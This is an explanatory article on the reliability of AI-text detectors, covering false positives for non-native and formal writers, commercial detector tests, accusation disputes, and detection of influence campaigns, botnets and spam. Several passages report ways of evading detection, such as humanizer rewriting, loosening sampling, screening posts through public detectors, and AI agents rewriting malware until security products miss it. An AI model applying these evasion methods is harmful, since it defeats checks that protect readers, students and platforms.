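Repeated testing raises each writer's risk of being falsely flagged. With a false positive rate of 5%, a student who submits 20 essays has a 64% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. At 0.5%, the chance is still 9.5%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found this effect in applications from before ChatGPT, where false positive rates were higher per applicant than per essay because applicants submit several essays.

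### Whose writing gets flagged by mistake

People with predictable wording are at the greatest risk of a false positive from a rank histogram. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) gives the extreme example of a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers. The correct list is always the same, so nobody can tell whether a person or a machine wrote it. Recipes and contracts carry a milder form of the same risk. Formal prose can also mislead trained detectors. In Creanga and Dinu's test, the false positive rate on scientific abstracts was 76.3%.

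A limited vocabulary has a similar effect. Text B, the invented human text from the histogram example, scored 0.29. If its author had known fewer English words and replaced nine of the red words and five of the purple ones with words from the top ten, the score would rise to 0.68, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the text.

For *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the American ones as machine-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than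 the others.

To test whether word choice was responsible, the researchers had ChatGPT edit both sets. The average false positive rate for the TOEFL essays fell to 11.77% when it made their vocabulary more like a native speaker's. Simplifying the American essays raised their rate to 56.65%. Because a machine had edited the simplified essays, flagging them was not clearly a mistake. But ChatGPT had edited the TOEFL essays too, and those received fewer flags than before, so the vocabulary change must have mattered more than the machine's involvement.

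A flag is very weak evidence that a TOEFL essay is machine-written, because the detectors flag so many human-written ones. Even if they caught every machine-written text, a flag would raise the probability of machine authorship from 10% to only 15% for a TOEFL essay, compared with 68% for an American essay.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The two groups of essays differed in task, source and writers' age as well as in language. Liang and colleagues also note that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2. In a larger check of 1,574 machine-learning papers submitted before ChatGPT's release, they found lower perplexity in abstracts from non-English-speaking countries. The difference was statistically significant, but not by much (p = 0.035).

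Binoculars, a newer score, did much better in a later test. Hans and colleagues reported in 2024 that it correctly classified 99.67% of essays by learners of English, whether or not someone had corrected the grammar. GLTR's histogram doesn't correct for predictable passages as Binoculars does, so this result is no reason to trust the histogram on these writers' work.

Running several detectors gives limited protection against a false positive, because they can make the same errors. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged at most about 3. The errors probably overlapped because most of the detectors depended on the same kind of signal. A second flag from a similar detector therefore adds much less evidence than the first, and multiplying the two factors in Bayes' rule would exaggerate the case against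 the writer.

### Text that the model has memorized

Famous texts can look machine-written because the detection model was trained on them. A model that has memorized a speech gives each next word a probability near 1, so every word has rank 1 and is colored green. The invented classifier from the histogram example gives a text with only green words a score of 0.95. Binoculars corrects for predictability, but it still gives the US Constitution a machine-like score.

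A human-written text need not be famous to be wrongly flagged. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from her own 2019 book in late 2022, and one detector gave 98.7% confidence that a machine had written a passage. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that text from a language model's training data tends to be unusually predictable to that model, which could explain the result. An unpublished manuscript does not have this problem unless it quotes published work at length.

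Memorization also complicates testing detectors. Researchers need texts they know people wrote, so they usually choose ones published before ChatGPT's release. A rank-based detector may find these harder to recognize as human than new writing, because the detection model may have memorized them. They may be easier for a trained detector, because its developers may have trained it on the same texts as examples of human writing.

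### Short texts and machine-edited writing

A flag on a short text is weaker evidence that a machine wrote it. In the earlier example, 5% of machine tokens and 12% of human tokens fell outside the top 100. A threshold that flags about 5% of human texts there catches about 98% of 200-token machine texts but only 54% of 50-token ones. If 10% of all the texts are machine-written, the share of flags that are correct falls from about 68% at 200 tokens to 54% at 50. Real tokens are not independent, so these figures are only a guide. OpenAI warned that its 2023 classifier was very unreliable on texts below 1,000 characters, which is less than 200 words.

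Machine editing raises a different problem, because true and false positive rates are defined only when every text counts as either human-written or machine-written. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They had Gemini 3 Flash improve each abstract and, separately, write a new one from the article. They ran Pangram and GPTZero at a threshold of 0.5. The table shows the share flagged among the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before chat assistants were available.

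| Version of the abstract | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Improved by Gemini | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Written by Gemini from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% |

For the improved versions, Gemini was instructed to write better, more human-sounding prose and was not limited to correcting grammar. The flags therefore correctly indicated that a machine had changed the wording, but they could not show whether the author or the machine had supplied the ideas.

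A flag can be misleading where the rules allow machine editing but forbid having a machine write the text. Suppose that among 1,000 essays, a machine wrote 100 and edited another 200, and that Pangram's rates are the same as for the abstracts. It would flag about 97 of the generated essays, 129 of the edited ones and none of the 700 that students wrote without help, so only 43% of its flags would point to a violation. Under a stricter rule, nearly all the flags would be justified. Authors Alliance mentions one at Berkeley Law that practically bans AI from coursework except for identifying sources.

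Similar problems arise in Arabic. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that the detector Originality flagged 8% of untouched human articles as machine-generated, and 88% after Mistral or Gemma 3 had lightly polished them.

Some products have a "mixed" label for such cases, but it is less reliable than their "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found very low false positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT when only the "AI" label counted as a positive. Also counting "mixed" and accepting less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's rate about tenfold. Pangram's rate was also much higher when "mixed" counted.

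Karr and colleagues also ran the detectors on 336 unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Pangram flagged 26.6% of the theology abstracts but only 2.1% of those in chemistry. The researchers link high scores to long words and academic vocabulary, and warn that detectors may treat disciplines unequally. But neither detector flagged any of the 152 older abstracts in theology and political science, so the style of these fields is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Authors in these fields may have used AI more often for their English prose.

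### The case for trusting commercial detectors

The strongest evidence in favour of commercial detectors comes from two economists at the University of Chicago. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram, Originality, GPTZero and a freely available RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 output. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020:

- 1,000 excerpts from novels
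- 300 news articles
- 200 blog posts
- 200 Amazon reviews
- 192 résumés
- 100 restaurant reviews

GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage at a temperature of 0.7, with similar content but different wording. The table shows error rates at a threshold of 0.5 and gives the rate of missed texts as a range across the four generators.

| Detector | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
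|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| Originality | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa caught almost every machine text only because it flagged almost everything. Pangram's result of zero errors in 1,992 texts is excellent, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. At that rate, and with 98% of machine texts caught, a flag would be right 87% of the time if 1% of texts were machine-generated, and 98.6% of the time if 10% were. The corresponding figures calculated for GLTR are 11.2% and 58.2%.

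Pangram did slightly worse on the 160 human passages of fewer than 50 words, flagging up to 2.5% of them, depending on the genre. GPTZero flagged up to 3.3%. Pangram still caught most of the short machine texts but missed some news passages by Claude Opus 4 and Gemini. Jabarian and Imas left Originality out of this comparison because it returned errors for some of the short passages.

They also ran every machine text through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to avoid detection. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages. Originality missed about 5% of the longer passages and up to 21% of the shorter ones, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres. But when Karr and colleagues tested a later version of Pangram on abstracts rewritten by a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, it flagged fewer than 4% of them. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that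 a person wrote the text if the writer might have used a humanizer.

Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions first set a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate they will accept. The institutions would then compare how many machine texts each detector misses at that rate, much as RAID does at 5%. Pangram was the only detector to meet a cap of 0.5% without losing much of its ability to catch machine text.

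An institution needs enough human texts to check whether a detector stays under a cap on its false positive rate. Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, at which Pangram missed only about 1% of texts from most of the generators. But one wrong flag among 1,992 texts is a rate of 0.05%, so a detector could meet this cap only if it had no false positives in the sample. Confirming a rate of 0.01% would take tens of thousands of human texts. A cap also has to hold for each group of writers, and the collection had no separate sample of second-language writers.

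Newer tests support the low false positive rates for some products. Epoch AI, a research organization, took 495 passages of about 500 words from pre-2022 work by 99 well-known writers. The June 2026 versions of Pangram and GPTZero produced no false positives, while the version of Originality from that month produced 19, 16 of them in fiction. Epoch AI also tested 297 passages that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from simple prompts, and no detector missed more than two. When the models imitated a particular author's style, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality 18%. Each detector missed about a quarter or more of the imitations of scientific writing.

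A detector with a low average false positive rate can still repeatedly flag a writer whose normal style triggers it. The test might miss such writers because its 495 passages came from only 99 people. Suppose a detector always flags one writer in a hundred and never flags the others. A random sample of 99 writers would include none of the writers it flags 37% of the time, and the test would then show a false positive rate of zero.

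In a smaller test, described in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero also made no errors in classifying 200 human texts from RAID and 200 newly generated ones. But results differ sharply between products. The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a test of five detectors on ten of its own articles from 2022 or earlier. Pangram gave every article an AI score of 0%, and Originality gave none more than 1%. ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5.3% to 76.3%, and Sidekicker's from 71% to 100%.

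Even good detectors often disagree about real publications. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated and 500 it had labelled as human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled as AI-generated and GPTZero labelled as human. Nobody knew whether a person or an AI had written each article, so the comparison does not show which detector was right.

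The evidence for Pangram, Originality and GPTZero does not apply to detectors that use rank histograms. Pangram and Originality are trained on large collections of human and machine writing, and according to Epoch AI, Pangram does not use perplexity. GPTZero does use perplexity and its variation across a text, but its commercial design is undisclosed, so its success does not show how well these signals would work alone. Pangram's error rate therefore cannot be used to support a positive result from GLTR.

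### OpenAI's classifier and the Workado case

OpenAI released a trained classifier on January 31, 2023. On a set of difficult English texts, it caught 26% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. A flag therefore multiplied the odds of machine authorship by only 2.9. If 10% of the texts checked were machine-written, 24% of flags would have been right. OpenAI published these figures with the tool and warned against using it as the main basis for a decision. On July 20, 2023, it withdrew the classifier because of its low accuracy.

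In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado, a company that sold a detector to the public, of advertising 98% accuracy without adequate evidence. The complaint alleged that Workado's model had been trained to classify only academic writing, while its customers mostly submitted marketing texts. The FTC put the model's accuracy outside academic writing at about 53%, which it compared to a coin toss.

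The FTC's own documents show how easily people confuse these measures. Its press release gives 53% as the accuracy on general content, but *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) reports that the model correctly classified about 53% of non-academic text generated by AI, which is a true positive rate. A positive result would have been strong evidence if the model flagged only 1% of human texts, but almost no evidence if it flagged half of them. Neither document gives the false positive rate, although both make clear that the evidence did not support the advertised 98%.

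Workado settled, and the FTC later approved a final order that bars the company from making claims about its detectors' effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also keep that evidence, inform eligible customers and report on its compliance. The order binds only Workado, so buyers of other detectors still have to ask what the advertised accuracy means and which texts the seller used to measure it.

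### Disputes among students, writers and editors

Accused writers often cannot find out why a detector flagged their text. In October 2026, NPR reported on Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years of experience. A prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample, which she said she had written herself. The client told NPR she had chosen someone else because of experience and fit, but McGraw believes she lost the job because of the flags. She now avoids dashes and certain words, and sometimes leaves out commas to make her writing look more human.

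A more serious case followed in November. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing About Authors' AI Use*, reports that a literary agent dropped a novelist after a British publisher ran the manuscript through Pangram. The novelist showed the agent eleven drafts, as well as notes on characters and plot. Kathleen Schmidt, who reposted an account of the case with the agent's letter, asked why Pangram had flagged the book when two other detectors had not.

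Karr and colleagues recommend that institutions look at drafts and revision histories before they punish anyone. Friedman objects that such material proves little, because a writer can use AI throughout the revision process. Suppose every honest novelist could produce drafts, and so could half of those who had used AI improperly. By Bayes' rule, producing drafts would then halve the odds of improper use. A 95% probability would fall only to about 90%, but a 50% probability would fall to 33%. Nobody has measured how many dishonest writers can produce convincing drafts, so the true effect is unknown.

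The novelist's case also shows the effect of large-scale screening. If publishers tested 10,000 human-written manuscripts with a detector that had a false positive rate of 0.05%, about five authors would come under suspicion. Each would face a detector with an excellent record and have little chance of finding out what went wrong.

Other publishers have reached different decisions about similar evidence. According to the Authors Guild, Pangram scored a winning story in the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize as 100% AI-generated. The prize's organizers and the magazine *Granta*, which published the story, stood by it and pointed out that detectors make mistakes. Hachette withdrew the novel *Shy Girl* over suspected AI use, but Jane Friedman emphasizes that the first evidence in that case came from readers who had analysed the book.

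Students have challenged accusations of AI use through appeals and in court. A student at the University of Houston-Downtown got an F for allegedly submitting AI-generated work and successfully appealed (Wallace, 2026, *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*). A University of Michigan student sued after she was put on disciplinary probation and had to write a 1,000-word reflective essay. *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (Reason, 2026) quotes her claim that writing traits related to her disabilities, which include anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, could be mistaken for AI. In July 2026, a judge refused to let her sue under a pseudonym but did not address whether she had used AI.

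The Authors Guild advises publishers never to cancel a contract because of a detector's result alone, and to give authors a full chance to defend themselves. Neil Clarke, the editor of the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that he does not use detectors to screen submissions, but that some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. Even so, he said, "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation." An editor can turn down a story without proving anything about its author, and the author can submit it elsewhere. A public accusation does more lasting damage, so it requires a much higher probability that a machine wrote the text.

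## Use against disinformation and spam

Social media companies and email providers handle millions of texts, and they usually want to know whether a post is part of a deception or a message is spam, rather than who wrote it. GLTR's designers hoped that detecting machine text would help with such problems. Whether it does depends on how strongly machine authorship correlates with deception, and on how well detectors work on the texts that deceivers produce.

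### Machine authorship and falsehood

Knowing whether a machine or a person wrote a text does not establish whether the text is true. Suppose 100 of 1,000 news articles are machine-written, and 20 of these and 45 of the 900 human-written ones contain false claims. A perfect authorship detector would flag the 100 machine-written articles. Only 20% of the flagged articles would contain false claims, and the detector would miss 45 of the 65 articles that do.

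Word ranks do not help to distinguish true statements from false ones. Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne all rank near the top as answers for Australia's capital, so GLTR would colour all three green.

*The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a much stronger detector could do better. It used the trained detector that comes with Grover, a language model trained on news, and fine-tuned that detector on examples for each task.

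In one test, Grover answered questions about CNN articles. The researchers discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and checked whether the rest were true. The test imitates two people using the same writing tool, an honest one who keeps only its correct suggestions and a malicious one who keeps only the false ones. In another test, the researchers reversed statements in New York Times articles by adding or deleting "not" or "no". They used GPT-2's probabilities to choose where to add negations. The table compares these tasks with the usual task of telling machine text from human text.

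| Task | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|
| True or false machine-written answers | 71% |
| Original articles or articles with 2 changed negations | 53% |
| The same with 6 changed negations | 65% |
| The same with 10 changed negations | 65% |
| Human-written or machine-written answers | 83% |
| Human-written articles or articles by GPT-2 XL | 94% |
| Human-written articles or articles with one machine-written sentence | 95% |

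The detector could find a single machine-written sentence in a human article, but it was much worse at telling whether such a sentence was true. Its 71% accuracy on the second task overstates its ability. Always choosing the more common label would have scored 51%, and a classifier that used only the answer's length scored 56%, because false answers tended to be longer. On answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

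The reversed statements would be especially hard to find with a rank histogram. Adding one top-ranked "not" to text B, the invented human text, could make a true statement false but would raise the share of green words only from 65% to 65.2%.

Checking facts worked better than studying style. A volunteer who saw only the articles and answers reached an F1 of 0.68, close to the detector's 0.71, while a second volunteer who could look things up reached 0.84. The second volunteer did better because they had information that the text did not contain, but the comparison is only suggestive, with one person in each condition and about 100 examples.

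Schuster and colleagues assume that honest and dishonest writers use the same tools. This was partly a prediction in 2019 but is now common. Where nobody has a legitimate reason to use a language model, showing that a machine wrote a text would be enough to expose a deceiver, but such settings are now rare.

Authorship still matters when the deception is about who wrote the text. An account that claims to belong to a nurse in Ohio is deceptive if a program runs it, even if every post is true. Four hundred comments on a proposed law mislead officials if one person generated them all and signed them with 400 names. Schuster and colleagues consider analysing style a good defence against machines that impersonate people. But detecting machine text does not prove impersonation, since 400 real citizens could each have asked a chat assistant to improve their comments. Investigators would also have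 to show that the comments came from one source.

### Why campaign texts are hard to test

Many posts are too short for a histogram. Suppose again that 5% of machine tokens and 12% of human tokens fall outside the top 100. For posts of 20 tokens, the strictest rule based on counting these tokens flags only posts that contain none. It would catch 36% of machine posts and wrongly flag 8% of human ones. A platform using this count could get its false positive rate down to 5% only by flagging nothing.

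Campaigns also use several languages, and a single threshold does not work well across them. In October 2026 the security company Alethea tracked Operation Doppelgänger, a Russian influence campaign. According to Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), the campaign aimed posts in English, French and Hebrew at elections in three countries.

Some of the material contains no new text for a detector to score. More than 1,000 of the campaign's accounts only quoted other posts without adding a word, and Alethea estimates that they did so at least 150,000 times in three days. Other campaigns mix machine text with human text. The Grover detector did well on mixed articles only after training on examples from the same attacker. Without that training, it caught 20% of articles in which a machine had written the last fifth, and 1% of those with a single machine-written sentence.

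The people behind a campaign can also choose the generator and its settings, and they have more reason to experiment with them than most students or novelists. In tests by Pu and colleagues, loosening the sampling rule was enough to defeat a rank-histogram classifier. An operator can also run each post through a public detector and publish only those it does not flag. Attackers already do this with other defences. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognized its malware, and rewrote it until they no longer did. The same loop would be easier to build for text, which does not have to work as a program after it is rewritten.

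Finally, deceptive machine text may be a small share of the text on a platform, in which case most of a detector's flags are wrong. A study of a Twitter botnet shows how severe this problem can be.

### The fox8 botnet

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found the botnet because its operator carelessly let some automated accounts tweet ChatGPT's refusals, which often began with a phrase such as "as an AI language model". They searched for the phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 9,112 accounts that had used it. The phrase alone was poor evidence of a bot, since 76 of the 100 accounts they checked by hand probably belonged to people quoting ChatGPT.

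But some of the other accounts kept linking to the same three websites. Someone had registered the sites' addresses within two days of each other, and all three led to the same server. The researchers followed these links to 1,140 accounts, which they named fox8 after one of the sites. The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency, used stolen selfies and followed one another. Two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two other accounts that had used the phrase.

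Every account in the sample had posted the telltale phrase, so the search would have missed any account in the network that had never posted it. An operator could also have prevented the discovery with a simple keyword filter.

The researchers then tested whether detectors would have found the accounts. Botometer, a tool that scores Twitter accounts on more than 1,000 features of their profiles and behaviour, detected almost none of them. GPTZero gave near-zero probabilities of machine authorship even for the refusals, which ChatGPT had certainly written. OpenAI's 2023 classifier gave high scores to most of the refusals, but it usually classified an account's tweets as human-written when the researchers joined them all into one document.

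Averaging the scores of separate tweets worked better than scoring joined tweets. On a scale from 0 to 100, the bots averaged 57.7 and a comparison group of 1,140 human accounts averaged 48.6. At the best threshold, 52.7, the F1 was 0.84. This fits the theory that a weak signal becomes useful over many posts, although the failure with joined tweets shows that how the posts are combined also matters.

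The detector reached an F1 of 0.84 despite a high false positive rate. Human scores varied much more than bot scores, with a standard deviation of 9.7 compared with 2.6. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the threshold catches about 97% of the bots and flags about 34% of the humans. These two rates give an F1 of 0.84 when half the accounts are bots. If only 1% of accounts were bots, fewer than 3% of flagged accounts would be bots.

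Yang and Menczer tried the method on a random sample of Twitter accounts from May 2023. Of the 3,870 accounts they could still reach, only 1,986 had at least one recent tweet in English that was not a retweet, so the detector could not score almost half. It flagged 815 of the 1,986, or 41%. The researchers examined the profiles and friends of the 250 accounts with the highest scores and looked for signs of coordination, but only a few accounts looked suspicious. Many had scored high because they had just one or two very short tweets, and even "Thank you" and "amen" scored above 60.

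These detectors date from early 2023, and later versions of GPTZero do much better on longer passages. Better software still could not determine whether a person or a machine wrote "amen", because the word is the same either way.

### How investigators found later campaigns

Much of what is known about recent campaigns comes from the companies whose models the operators used. These companies can read the instructions behind a text as well as the text itself. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI reported on more than 40 networks that broke its rules, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Its June 2026 report describes operators who asked ChatGPT to polish work reports about their own operation, and those work reports revealed how they tried to stay hidden.

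A provider may also notice a campaign before anyone else. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reports that Anthropic described nine influence operations in September 2026, some with hundreds of fake accounts. Social media companies can detect such operations once posts circulate, but Anthropic said, "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built."

A case involving a false think tank shows that machine authorship is useful as a lead, but only to a limited extent. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation into AI-generated social media posts led the company to the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. People in Russia had told ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute and to hide any sign that they were Russian. The institute's website published a "sovereignty index" that favoured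 Russia.

ChatGPT had not written the website's articles. OpenAI sampled 36 of them, and 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some under a false author's name. A good detector might well have correctly judged these articles to be human-written, which would have made the false institute look more genuine. Searching for the original texts exposed the deception. Another clue was an article about Germany's "Svetofor coalition". "Svetofor" is a Slavic word for a traffic light, which suggests machine translation from Russian or a related language.

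In October, OpenAI reported two similar operations in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Russian one had a supposed research platform, and the Iranian one planted articles and posted comments in bulk. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) also mentions invented journalists. Both operations mainly deceived people about who was speaking, and evidence of authorship can help to expose that kind of deception.

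Providers lose sight of an operation that moves to another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (early 2026) described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but status reports that the user later asked it to edit suggested that the campaign had gone ahead. The reports also described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models run on the operators' own computers, where no outside company can monitor their use.

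Alethea had no access to anyone's prompts when it investigated Doppelgänger. It relied on how the accounts behaved and what they had in common:

- More than 50 invented people on X posted in bursts that were timed to the second, once each.
- Their accounts were all created on September 6 and 7, and most of the accounts that amplified them on October 5.
- Sixteen link addresses led through a single redirect server to copies of three real news sites.

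Shared servers, new accounts and rapid posting are equally strong signs of a disinformation or spam campaign whether people or machines write the posts. They are also harder to disguise than wording, because an operator would need separate servers, older accounts and a slower schedule.

Evidence of coordination can be weak too. OpenAI once found that an account in one Chinese operation had posted the same images as accounts in another, but judged that this was not enough to show the two were connected. People who share a political view also post the same pictures and slogans without coordinating.

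Provider reports are a biased sample. They contain only operations that used the provider's model and that the provider noticed, and Anthropic says it selects the most notable cases over typical ones. The reports therefore cannot show what share of campaigns a text detector would find. They do show that a campaign's use of machine text is weak evidence of its influence. OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and it attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but considers their effect on public opinion an open question.

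### Estimating the share of machine text

Some questions do not require a verdict on any single text. A researcher may want to know how much of a site's content is machine-written, or whether the share is growing. The unknown is then the base rate, b, and the share that a detector flags is

flagged share = TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)

The first term counts machine texts that the detector catches, and the second counts human texts that it wrongly flags. Solving for b gives

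true share = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose GLTR flags 8% of a large collection and performs as it did in RAID, where it flagged 62.6% of machine-generated texts and 5% of human-written ones. The estimated share of machine-generated text in the collection is then (8 − 5)/(62.6 − 5), or about 5.2%.

With 10,000 texts, chance variation in the number of flags would usually change this estimate by less than one percentage point, even though only 41% of the flags would be correct. The estimate can be more accurate than the individual flags because it requires knowing only how many human texts the detector flags, not which ones.

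The calculation is only as good as the two rates, and a larger collection does not correct an error in them.

| True positive rate | False positive rate | Estimated share when 8% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 62.6% | 5% | 5.2% |
| 35.4% | 5% | 9.9% |
| 62.6% | 7% | 1.8% |

The second row uses GLTR's detection rate for MPT 30B, the hardest generator to detect in RAID. If all the machine texts came from that model, the true share would be nearly twice the first estimate. An error of two percentage points in the false positive rate matters even more, cutting the estimate by about two thirds. Such an error is easy to make if the human texts in the collection differ from those used to measure the rate.

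In the Twitter sample, the detector flagged 41% of random accounts. With the comparison group's approximate true and false positive rates of 97% and 34%, the formula puts the share of bots at about 12%. If the false positive rate among random accounts was 41%, the share was zero. The manual check makes zero more plausible, and so does the finding that random accounts with at least four usable tweets did not score significantly differently from the human comparison group.

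Trends are easier to measure than levels. If the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) stay the same over time, the false positives cancel out, and the change in the true share equals the change in the flagged share divided by TPR − FPR. But a new generator can change the true positive rate. Suppose the true share stays at 5.2% while writers switch from the average RAID generator to MPT 30B. The flagged share would fall from 8% to 6.6%, and someone who still used the old rates would conclude that the true share had dropped to 2.7%.

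### Machine-written articles on news sites

In *Machine-Made Media*, Hanley and Durumeric (2023) measured such a trend on 1,059 sites that researchers had classed as unreliable and 2,015 mainstream ones. They collected 15.46 million English articles published between January 2022 and May 2023, and left out any under 1,000 characters because detectors are unreliable on short texts.

Their detector was a classifier whose machine-written training articles came from 19 models and several decoding strategies. The researchers added reworded and paraphrased versions to prepare it for attempts at evasion. At the default threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged 5.8% of 10,000 human-written articles from 2015, so they raised the threshold to 0.98, which reduced that rate to 1%. The classifier then still caught 97.2% of machine articles in its main tests, but only 63.9% of human articles that ChatGPT had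 rewritten.

The table gives the share of articles flagged, averaged over sites.

| Sites | January 2022 | May 2023 | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 0.88% | 1.39% | 57.3% |
| Unreliable | 0.39% | 2.22% | 474% |

These levels are not reliable estimates of the true shares. At the 1% false positive rate measured on the 2015 test set, the detector would have flagged about 1% of articles even on a site with no machine text, but in January 2022 it flagged fewer than that on both kinds of site. The false positive rate on these articles must therefore have been lower, but nobody knows by how much. The relative increase of 474% is uncertain for the same reason. If 0.3 percentage points of both figures for unreliable sites were false positives, the real share grew from 0.09% to 1.92%, or about twentyfold.

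The absolute increase, about 1.8 percentage points for unreliable sites, is more certain. If the false positive rate stayed constant, the real increase was between about 1.9 points (at a true positive rate of 97%) and 2.9 points (at 64%). A separate count also suggests an increase. Hanley and Durumeric searched all the articles for stock ChatGPT messages, such as "as an AI language model", and found almost none at the start of 2022 but nearly six a day by the end of April 2023. Some of these articles may only have quoted ChatGPT, but that would not explain why the detector also flagged more articles.

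After ChatGPT's release, machine-generated text increased markedly on unreliable sites and small mainstream sites, but not on large mainstream ones. Among both unreliable and mainstream sites, the least popular had the largest increase, which fits the idea of cheap, mass-produced content.

The same data also support distinguishing whether a machine wrote a text from whether the text is false. In January 2022, the detector flagged a larger share of articles on mainstream sites than on unreliable ones, so anyone using it to find misinformation would have looked first at the more reliable sites. One flagged article was a Reuters report on stock market movements, and news organizations had openly used software for routine financial and sports stories for years. Readers had no reason to distrust such a report, whether it was written by a program or by a person following a template.

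### Spam, fraudulent email and reviews

Email is better suited to estimating the share of machine-generated text, because security companies keep old messages. Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the security company Barracuda on a large collection of unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They treated messages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as human-written and used them to measure the false positive rate (Barracuda, *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, 2025). This avoids a weakness of the news study, because the human examples are of the same kind and from the same source as the messages under test.

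The researchers estimated that language models had generated 51% of spam by April 2025. The share was only 14% for business email compromise, in which a criminal typically asks a senior employee for a payment. These attacks target particular people, so an attacker has less need to produce text in bulk.

The estimated share of machine-written emails is less sensitive to errors in the false positive rate when that share is high, because there are fewer human texts to flag by mistake. For a detector that catches 95% of machine-written emails, a one-point error in the false positive rate moves an estimate of 51% by about half a point and an estimate of 14% by almost a full point. Human spam may also have changed since 2022. If spammers have learned to write more formally without AI, the false positive rate measured on older messages is too low for current ones. Most recipients in the collection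 were in countries where English is widely spoken, so the shares may not hold elsewhere.

The machine-written emails were more formal and contained fewer mistakes than human-written ones, but sounded no more urgent. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) quotes the lead researcher, Wei Hao, as saying that attackers mainly use AI to improve their emails' quality, not to change their strategy. Barracuda also found sets of reworded versions of one message, which suggests that attackers test which wordings get past filters and attract clicks.

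None of this makes machine authorship a good test for spam. The 51% is the share of spam that is machine-written, but a filter has to be based on the share of machine-written email that is spam. That depends on how often honest people use AI for their email. If machines wrote 20% of legitimate messages, learning that a machine wrote an email would multiply the odds of spam by 51/20, or about 2.6. If they wrote 40%, the factor would be 1.3. For business email compromise, machine authorship would count slightly in a message's favour if machines wrote more than 14% of legitimate business mail.

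Barracuda had also identified the emails in the collection as unwanted or malicious without needing to know who wrote them. Filters can use the sender, links and attachments, but better wording removes one of their clues. Teesside University's *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* warns that filters tuned to suspicious links and known domains no longer suffice against convincing AI-written messages. A writing-style score could be one signal among several, particularly for a message with no link, but filters would have to account for how common AI has become in ordinary mail. Comparing messages directly may be more useful for detecting reworded copies, since twenty nearly identical requests sent to twenty companies are suspicious whoever wrote them.

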